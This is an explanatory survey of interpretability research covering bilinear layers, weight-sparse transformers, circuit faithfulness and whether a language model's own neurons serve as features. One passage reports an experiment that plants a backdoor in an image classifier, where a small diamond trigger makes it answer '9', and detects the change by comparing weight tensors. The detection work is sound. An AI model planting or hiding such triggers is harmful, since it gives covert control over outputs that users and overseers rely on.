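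g(x)_a = (Σⱼ W_aj xⱼ)(Σₖ V_ak xₖ) = Σⱼ Σₖ W_aj V_ak xⱼ xₖ

Each product is therefore a sum over pairs of inputs, and each pair has a fixed coefficient, B_ajk = W_aj V_ak. These coefficients form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional table with one axis for the products and two for the inputs. The slice for a single product is a square matrix, called its interaction matrix. P takes weighted sums of the products, so each of the layer's final outputs also has an interaction matrix, which is the same weighted sum of the slices.

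The products xⱼxₖ and xₖxⱼ are equal, so only the sum of B_ajk and B_akj affects the output. Researchers replace both coefficients with their average, which makes every interaction matrix symmetric without changing the layer's output.

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposed bilinear layers as a way around the obstacle that ReLU poses. Finding out which of a ReLU layer's gates are on generally requires running the layer, which is circular if the aim is to explain what the layer does. A bilinear layer replaces the gates with Wx, which is a linear function of the input, so a change of basis can rewrite it in terms of features.

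Sharkey also used bilinear layers to extend the sum of paths for one-layer transformers to include MLP layers, which Elhage and colleagues could not do. The input to the MLP layer is the token's own vector plus a contribution from each attention head. A bilinear layer multiplies this sum by itself, so its output splits into terms for the token with itself, the token with each head, and each pair of heads. Once the attention patterns are fixed, every term has fixed coefficients.

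### A two-input example

We can use the directions from the linear example, (2, 1) for windows and (1, 1) for wheels. Suppose a bilinear layer computes the single product

y = (x₁ − x₂)(2x₂ − x₁) = −x₁² + 3x₁x₂ − 2x₂²

Its interaction matrix has the rows (−1, 1.5) and (1.5, −2), which mean little by themselves. An input with windows at strength p and wheels at strength q is the vector (2p + q, p + q). Substituting this gives x₁ − x₂ = p and 2x₂ − x₁ = q, so

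y = pq

In terms of features, the matrix has the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). If each feature is either absent or present, the layer computes the AND of the two features.

If the columns of D are the feature directions and Q is an interaction matrix, the matrix of interactions between features is DᵀQD. This formula needs no inverse, so it works even when there are more features than dimensions, although the resulting matrix then also contains interference weights.

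The coefficient for windows and wheels stays the same whatever other features are present, whereas an interaction at a ReLU can change with them. A third feature only adds products that include it.

A layer built only from products has no term for the effect of one feature alone. Adding constants, as in (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c), adds that term. This is equivalent to giving the layer an extra input that always equals 1, so that a feature's own effect is its interaction with that input.

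### Splitting an interaction matrix into eigenvectors

An output with 512 inputs has 131,328 distinct pairs, too many to read. But every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, …, its eigenvectors, and matching numbers λ₁, λ₂, …, its eigenvalues, for which

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)²

This sum contains no products between different eigenvectors, so we can examine each one separately and drop those with small eigenvalues. For windows and wheels, it is

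pq = ½((p + q)/√2)² − ½((p − q)/√2)²

With a window alone, both squares equal ½ and the two terms cancel. With a window and a wheel, the first square is 2 and the second is 0, which gives 1.

Eigenvectors are not necessarily features. Squaring removes the sign, so an input and its opposite have the same effect. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues also depend on the choice of coordinates. In terms of x₁ and x₂, the same layer has eigenvalues of about 0.08 and −3.08 instead of ½ and −½, because the window and wheel directions are not perpendicular.

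### Digits, and a circuit for "not"

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied this method to trained networks. Their image classifiers had one bilinear layer, and the ten digits provided ready-made output directions. For the digit 5, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. The two most important positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two to the curve at the bottom. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

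The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs of the same network, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image, which is a sign of overfitting. The researchers could see this without running the network on any data. They used these eigenvectors to construct patterns that, when added to images, made the network misclassify them.

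Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public challenge to work out the rule behind an image classifier. The classifier labelled an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. They trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the hidden picture. The squaring makes the picture and its negative count equally, as the task requires. They couldn't apply the method to the challenge's original network because it was not bilinear.

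For language, they trained a six-layer transformer on simple stories, with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before and after its MLP layers. One feature after the fourth layer is active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its largest coefficients pair negation features with features that promote words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature has much effect by itself, so they combine as an AND, as in the car example. The eigenvalues also fit an AND, with one large positive value (0.62) and one large negative value (−0.66). An approximation using only the eigenvectors for these two values had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 when the feature was active.

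The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but they also measured how well a few eigenvectors approximate features in general, in three models with up to 335 million parameters. The average correlation was about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most features exceeded 0.75 with two. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. The measurements included only inputs on which the feature was active, so they show that a few eigenvectors can roughly predict how strong an active feature is, but not that they can predict when it becomes active.

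The result also depended on how much the SAE was trained. With 16 times as much training, the average correlation using two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A layer can therefore seem more complex than it is because the SAE is undertrained, even when its reconstruction error looks adequate.

The description still contains a nonlinearity after ReLU is removed from the layer. The coefficients determine an SAE feature's pre-activation, but the SAE then keeps only the 30 strongest features and sets the others to zero. The description also needs a very large number of coefficients. Each SAE on the story model's 512-dimensional layers has 2,048 features, so each output feature has about 2.1 million coefficients, one for each possible pair of input features. All the output features together have 4.3 billion, over a thousand times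 as many as the layer's 3.1 million weights. Only 30 input features are active on any one token, so at most 465 pairs matter for each output feature on that token, but a description that holds for every input has to include all the pairs.

### Stacking bilinear layers

Stacking bilinear layers brings back high-order interactions, since a stack of L layers computes a polynomial of degree 2^L. With three layers and 256 inputs, each output could have about 500 trillion terms.

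*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the polynomial without writing out its terms. The layers' weights store the polynomial compactly as a chain of small tensors, and linear algebra can compute some of its properties directly from that chain. The paper's algorithm first changes the axes between layers so that each layer preserves lengths and angles, without changing the output. Then, for each connection between two layers, it computes a small matrix that measures how much each direction contributes to the whole polynomial, taking into account all the layers before and after. It uses the eigenvectors of this matrix to rank the directions and discards the least important. The computation grows as L·h⁴, where h is the number of dimensions, or about 13 billion steps for this example.

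They tested it on a three-layer network that reads house numbers in photographs with about 85% accuracy. Discarding about 70% of the dimensions between layers didn't reduce the accuracy, and discarding 90% reduced it only slightly. When they analysed each layer's weights separately, between 83 and 229 dimensions seemed important at each connection, compared with between 2 and 13 for the full algorithm, which looks at the whole network.

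The simplified network was easy to describe. In the first two layers, about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices came from interactions with the constant input, so these layers were nearly linear. Most of the multiplication between features happened in the last layer. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace that layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like typical digits.

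This was a weak test of depth, because a network with one bilinear layer reached 83.8% accuracy, only 1.6 percentage points less than the network with three. The early layers may have been nearly linear because the task hardly required them. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have complex interactions across layers that are harder to interpret. The method also finds perpendicular directions, which can't outnumber the dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition.

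### Comparing networks without data

To check whether a rewritten network is faithful, researchers usually compare its outputs or activations with the original's on a sample of inputs. This can miss differences that appear only on other inputs. For bilinear networks, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose comparing the tensors instead. Their tensor similarity is a cosine:

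sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two networks' symmetric tensors, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩.

For example, one layer might compute window × wheel with a single product, while another computes ¼(window + wheel)² − ¼(window − wheel)² with two. Their weights differ, but they have the same interaction matrix, so their similarity is 1. A layer that computes window × wheel and one that computes window² have a similarity of 0. If every image in a dataset contained windows and wheels at equal strength, these last two layers would give the same outputs, so comparing outputs would not reveal the difference.

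For deep networks, the method works through the layers without constructing the full tensor. It keeps a table G with an entry for every pair of dimensions, one from each network. The table starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it by

G′ = P_A[(W_A G W_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G V_Bᵀ) + (W_A G V_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G W_Bᵀ)]P_Bᵀ

Adding up the diagonal of the last table gives ⟨A, B⟩, apart from a constant factor that cancels in the cosine.

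This shortcut allows for swapping the two factors within a layer, which changes nothing, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues leave out rearrangements across layers because checking them all would require the full tensor. For example, two networks that compute (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄) always give the same output, yet the formula above gives them a similarity of 0. Two deep networks with a score of 1 therefore compute the same function, up to scale, but networks with a low score may do so too.

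In one experiment, the researchers continued training a house-number classifier on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond added and were labeled "9". The network learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond, but still behaved normally on ordinary images. To test how clearly different measures showed this change, the researchers compared the average similarity between versions of the network from the same side of the change with the average similarity between versions from opposite sides.

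| Measure | Drop in similarity across the change |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the output "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last measure is the clearest, but using it requires knowing about the diamond. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images, although it did not show what triggered the new behaviour. The researchers also used it to follow the training of a two-layer language model with bilinear attention and no MLP layers, where it showed transitions that other measures blurred. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments detect changes better than they identify the parts responsible. Tensor similarity also gives weight to inputs that never occur in practice, which helps to find hidden behaviour but may also register differences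 that don't matter.

### What removing ReLU costs

In the house-number experiments of Dooms and colleagues, bilinear layers were slightly less accurate than ReLU layers at every depth. They would be of limited interest if they performed much worse than the layers they replace.

| Layers | Bilinear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

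Pearce and colleagues found that small language models with SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data than those with bilinear layers to reach the same loss. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared because each bilinear step was faster. When data is limited, however, longer training may not close the gap. Dooms and colleagues note that in this setting ReLU networks keep improving with more passes through the same examples, while bilinear networks sometimes do not.

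*Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports the largest comparison of models trained from scratch. It covers four language models of about 500 million parameters, which combine bilinear or SwiGLU layers with ordinary or bilinear attention. Bilinear attention multiplies two sets of attention scores instead of using the usual function that turns scores into shares, which makes attention a polynomial as well. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of data than the standard one to reach the same loss. Bilinear and SwiGLU layers performed about equally well, so nearly all of the extra batches were due to bilinear attention.

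The author estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. Bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters in this comparison. Ordinary attention ran faster because it used optimised software, but the author ignored this by counting steps instead of time. Smaller bilinear models did much worse than standard ones. The author suspects that this was because the training settings had been tuned for standard models of that size, and doesn't take it as evidence that bilinear models improve faster with scale. The attention layers also normalised some of their vectors, so a small part of the model was not a polynomial.

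It may also be possible to convert existing models. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the curved part of the activation function in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with SwiGLU layers, during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. However, the converted model is a different network, so explaining it doesn't automatically explain the original.

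### Whether bilinear layers learn simpler computations

A layer that can be decomposed exactly may still have learned something complicated. One informal experiment compared small bilinear, SwiGLU and ReLU networks trained on the same tasks until all three were almost always right. The experimenter concluded that the bilinear networks learned the cleanest computations and the ReLU networks the messiest, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears.

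One task was addition modulo 97. The experimenter compared each network with an ideal table of answers that uses all 97 frequencies equally. The bilinear network came close to this table, while the ReLU network used only five to seven frequencies. The ReLU network's solution is arguably simpler, if simpler means shorter to describe. It also resembles the network that Yip and colleagues rewrote as an integral.

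On multiplication, about 25 directions accounted for 90% of the bilinear network's table of scores, compared with at least twice as many for the ReLU network. The architecture guaranteed much of this result, because the bilinear network represented each number with 32 dimensions, so its formula could not have produced a table with more than 32 independent directions.

In the third task, the networks learned to give the next of 400 points on a circle. The experimenter turned each network's output probabilities into a table and applied it repeatedly. The bilinear network's table still gave the right answer after 80 steps, while SwiGLU's did so for about 50 and ReLU's for fewer than five. Small probabilities of wrong answers accumulate when the table is applied many times, so this test mainly measures how confident the networks' answers were and gives little evidence about the computation inside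 them.

Bilinear networks trained on language are also still hard to understand. In 2026, a researcher working on bilinear transformers reported that they still could not interpret even one the size of GPT-2 small. Removing ReLU makes the interactions explicit, but there are still too many of them to understand.

### Setting most weights to zero

Weight-sparse transformers keep the nonlinearity but reduce the number of connections. If a neuron has only three inputs, there are only eight possible combinations of active inputs, so even a complicated interaction is easy to write down. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models on Python code at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

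After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The number they kept fell gradually during training, from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only the strongest quarter of the activations at various points in the network. These limits discourage a model from spreading a concept over many neurons, because each neuron has few connections with which to collect or distribute it.

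To test whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits of sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with a similar loss on Python code.

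The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's value to find the opening mark and copies the second's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts. Together, these neurons and the head's channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so researchers may be able to find such a circuit without choosing a task first.

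Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list. The researchers predicted that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would raise the average and that a very long list would dilute it, causing mistakes. Both kinds of input caused mistakes in the complete model, and long lists also caused them in ordinary models of similar ability. These correct predictions about new kinds of input are much better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit.

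Other circuits were more complicated. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified account omits other components that have another 1,217 connections. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### The cost of sparse weights

Sparse models need between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of fixed size sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

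They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with small translators called bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's at every layer. In the sparse model, they changed the channel that records the type of quotation mark, and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change for a different task had a weaker effect. These two examples suggest that the models share some features, but they don't show that both models compute them in the same way.

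### Circuits that do the task differently from the model

Searching for small circuits can produce a misleading explanation. Drori tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), using two-layer sparse models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than an ordinary model, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several experiments showed that a circuit could perform a task in a way that the full model did not.

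In one, Drori searched for a circuit that continued sentences such as "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten nodes.

Some parts of the model also play different roles in the circuit. When the full model chooses a pronoun, one attention head attends mainly to the name. In the circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, which works only because the search removed everything that would have contributed information from the other words. Another node distinguishes questions from statements in the circuit, but not in the full model.

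A further test used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search used only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs produced a circuit that performed well. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits chose the opposite of the second name's gender, so anyone who relied on them would have mispredicted what the model does.

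Drori emphasises that these results are evidence against the search more than against sparse training. Drori also replaced removed nodes with zero, an important difference from the original work, which used their average value. Zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would require about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damages the model's performance, but this doesn't rule out the problem, since a node can be necessary in the model while doing a different job in the circuit.

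As a possible remedy, a researcher replying to Drori suggested having an opponent choose which nodes outside the circuit to remove, trying to make the circuit fail, instead of removing them all at once. This would prevent a circuit from relying on a convenient combination of removals. Nobody has yet shown whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than ordinary ones under such a test.

Researchers have also begun to examine sparse models one weight at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M. Each explanation has to cover more than one task, because the same weight can be part of many circuits and do something different in each.

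## Using the network's own neurons as features

Sparse and bilinear networks are easier to describe, but they don't explain the networks already in use. The simplest features for an existing network would be its own neurons. An activation function acts on each neuron separately. If each neuron means something, the function already acts on meaningful units, and researchers don't need to train a substitute such as a transcoder.

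Researchers stopped using neurons as features because many neurons respond to inputs with nothing obvious in common. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field began using learned dictionaries instead. In 2026, several groups re-examined the neurons of current language models and found them easier to interpret than expected.

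### What a gated neuron responds to

Most current language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. A SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of its input x and combines them into an activation a:

g = w_gate · x
u = w_up · x
a = g · sigmoid(g) · u

The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector, w_down, by *a* and adds the result to the layer's output. Gemma models replace g·sigmoid(g) with GELU, which has a similar shape.

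| g | u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.57 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.57 |
| −3 | 3 | −0.43 |
| −3 | −3 | 0.43 |

The activation is large only when g is positive, so g works like a gate. The sign of u then determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts w_down. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common, and they count each neuron as two features, one for each sign.

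When g is large, g·sigmoid(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the product gu, as in a bilinear layer. We can write this product as a difference of squares:

gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

If g and u are about equal, (g − u)² is nearly zero. The activation then depends on g + u, which measures the input along the single direction w_gate + w_up. If u is close to −g, (g + u)² is nearly zero, and the activation depends on the input along w_up − w_gate.

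Shabalin and Piotrowski reach the same result through the slope of the activation, which is approximately u·w_gate + g·w_up. When g = u = 4, the slope points along the sum of the two weight vectors. When g = 4 and u = 2, it points 18 degrees away from that sum if the vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The vectors were roughly perpendicular in the models surveyed, and the average slopes of 300 neurons in Gemma 3 4B roughly matched the prediction.

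A strongly active neuron therefore has approximately the same form as a transcoder feature, with one direction it reads and one it writes. The approximation gets worse when the gate is partly closed or when g and u have very different sizes.

### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

In Marks and colleagues' circuits for choosing verb forms, neurons seemed to be much worse units than SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons wrongly treated the entries of an MLP layer's output vector as neurons. Those entries come after the layer's last matrix, in a space where no axes are special. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations between the nonlinearity and that matrix.

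They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb should be "like", not "likes". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 other pairs. One test fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average value to see whether the model still preferred the correct verb. Another fixed the neurons in the circuit to see whether that preference disappeared. Using the activations inside the layer made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

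Neurons still did slightly worse than SAE features until the researchers improved the ranking. Their method computes each neuron's influence in a copy of the model linearised around one input, much as Golden did. With this ranking, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The approximation affected only the choice of neurons, because the tests ran on the original model.

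The researchers then traced how Llama answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". Using a cross-layer transcoder, Anthropic researchers had found the same kinds of groups in a different model. Suppressing the Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. Across a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

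These interventions are good evidence that some neurons have the roles their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons in the circuit, which the researchers did not include when they chose the 23. And intervening on the group for the general idea of a state did not change the model's top answer.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A transcoder is trained on a layer's inputs and outputs, without reference to the individual neurons. If it still learns features that match neurons, this suggests that the neurons are useful units. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such matches in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In most of the transcoders, these features formed a distinct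 cluster.

Neuron features were a minority of each dictionary but were active much more often than other features. The table gives results for four Gemma models, each with a transcoder of about 262,000 features at a layer two thirds of the way through.

| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
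| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features account for nearly all of the match between a transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobian from all the other features together had a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with the original layer's. This comparison covers only small changes to the input, so the other features may still predict the effects of larger changes.

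Shabalin and Piotrowski tested larger changes on addition, which earlier work had traced in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in a single layer. They found the matching neuron features in transcoders for that layer, and removing the features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

They also trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer, changing only the random starting weights, to see which features appeared both times. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of these were neuron features. Having about thirty times as many features only slightly more than doubled the number that were reproducible. But more than half of the reproducible features in the million-feature transcoders were not neuron features, so transcoders also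 reliably learn features that are not copies of neurons.

Some of the remaining features may be left over from random initialization. In one kind of transcoder, the features that did not match neurons had often stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. In another kind, most features that were ever active had moved far from where they started, so this explanation doesn't apply to transcoders in general.

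### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders reconstruct a layer's output more accurately than its strongest neurons do, even when a trained linear map corrects the neurons' output. With that map, the neurons preserve the model's predictions better than transcoders do, but they lose this advantage without it. Without the map, their reconstruction in Gemma 3 4B is also worse than always guessing the average output.

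Transcoders also contain features that are more specific than neurons. On 113 classification tasks, the best single neuron did at least as well overall as the best single transcoder feature in all eight models tested. The transcoder features did better only on tasks that involved recognising a particular two-word phrase, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tested another 1,500 phrases. The best neurons still distinguished text with a phrase from text without it, with an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. But the text that most strongly activated each chosen unit contained the right phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons were probably detecting something broader that tends to accompany the phrase.

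This result depends on the transcoder. For one Qwen model, a standard transcoder passed the stricter test on 2.6% of phrases, while a version trained to work at several dictionary sizes passed on 21.7%. Neurons may also be more specific in models that have more of them. In a Gemma 4 model with many more neurons, the neurons passed the stricter test on 20.1% of phrases.

A transcoder can also separate meanings that neurons combine. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active, and each has several meanings. Transcoder features that each combine two to four neurons respond more specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski present this as preliminary evidence that some neurons mix meanings that a better choice of directions can separate.

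### How many jobs a neuron has

Transcoders can show that neurons are useful units, but not how many meanings each neuron has. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each sign separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

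Cammarata attributes much of the change to better tools and architectures. In InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the network's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% were. Neurons in smaller versions of the network covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, and did not combine unrelated things.

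Cammarata also withdraws an influential piece of evidence for superposition, the car feature that InceptionV1 seemed to spread over its dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah, now says that no later neuron reads that combination. This doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated functions developed in steps, from one meaning to a related one. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why one neuron responds to all these inputs, but a description of the finished network still has to list them all.

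The essay calls itself an informal working hypothesis, and the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata says the figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes a similar point about the whole debate. Researchers variously require a unit to respond to coherent inputs, detect a particular concept, have a short description, play one causal role or resist being split into smaller parts. A neuron can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

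*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) judges neurons by what they add to the residual stream as well as by what activates them. One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs have little else in common, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

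They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a description could use the same names for directions in most layers. Facts were more spread out, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

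Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with a tool called the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that it averages Jacobians over many positions in text, and that very noisy slopes at some positions can corrupt the average. The average is also a linear summary of the later layers, so it can miss effects that depend on which gates in those layers are open.

Neurons are already useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their inputs and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods.

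### Predicting when a neuron will be active

A description of a neuron should predict its activations on new text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small, parallel MLP layers called experts. They first traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped the neuron's activations into modes according to these connections. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the rest.

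The researchers used AI agents to run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it. Given only the description, another model distinguished passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy for a neuron with a narrow subject, because random text rarely mentions that subject. Predicting the neuron's activation on each token is harder. When the researchers removed a neuron and substituted the predicted values for its strong activations, the substitution repaired 73% of the damage it could have repaired.

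The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens. This is better evidence than a good match to existing examples, because the text was new. It doesn't test whether a description is complete, since a neuron may also respond to things that the description leaves out.

### How many neurons each token needs

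A short description of each neuron helps less if thousands of neurons matter for every word. Tigges and colleagues tested how many matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, which increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this left out the shared expert, which processes every token. If its neurons are included, the procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same increase in loss.

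The study then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to meet this standard. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many for each token.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
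|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are consistent with the circuits of about 100 neurons. Arora and colleagues asked only which neurons determine the choice between two forms of a verb. They fixed the other neurons at their average values over similar sentences, which preserved whatever those sentences had in common. The later study set the other neurons to zero and required the model to predict all of its text almost as well as before. A complete description has to meet something like the later study's standard.

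The table also doesn't show that transcoders are more concise. The transcoder for one layer of Gemma 3 27B has about 41 active features per token, while 286,000 neurons over 62 layers is about 4,600 per layer. But replacing every layer with a transcoder usually increases the loss by far more than 2.9%, so the two counts correspond to different levels of accuracy.

The neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look more specialised than they are. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study did not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

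### Weak activations, early layers and unusual text

The favourable results mostly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their distribution. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how easily one can distinguish texts that activate a unit from other texts. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used texts from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used texts from the whole range of activations.

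Weak activations are often recognisably related to the strong ones. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect from informal work that weak activations can be just as interpretable as strong ones, but they did not study them systematically. The effects of many weak activations can add up, so we can't assume that they don't matter when rewriting the network.

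Neurons also seem to be less suitable units in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of transcoder activations that came from neuron features was close to zero in the first layers and passed 50% only around the middle of the network. This may be because early neurons have more meanings, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. The result may also depend on how researchers initialise and train the transcoder.

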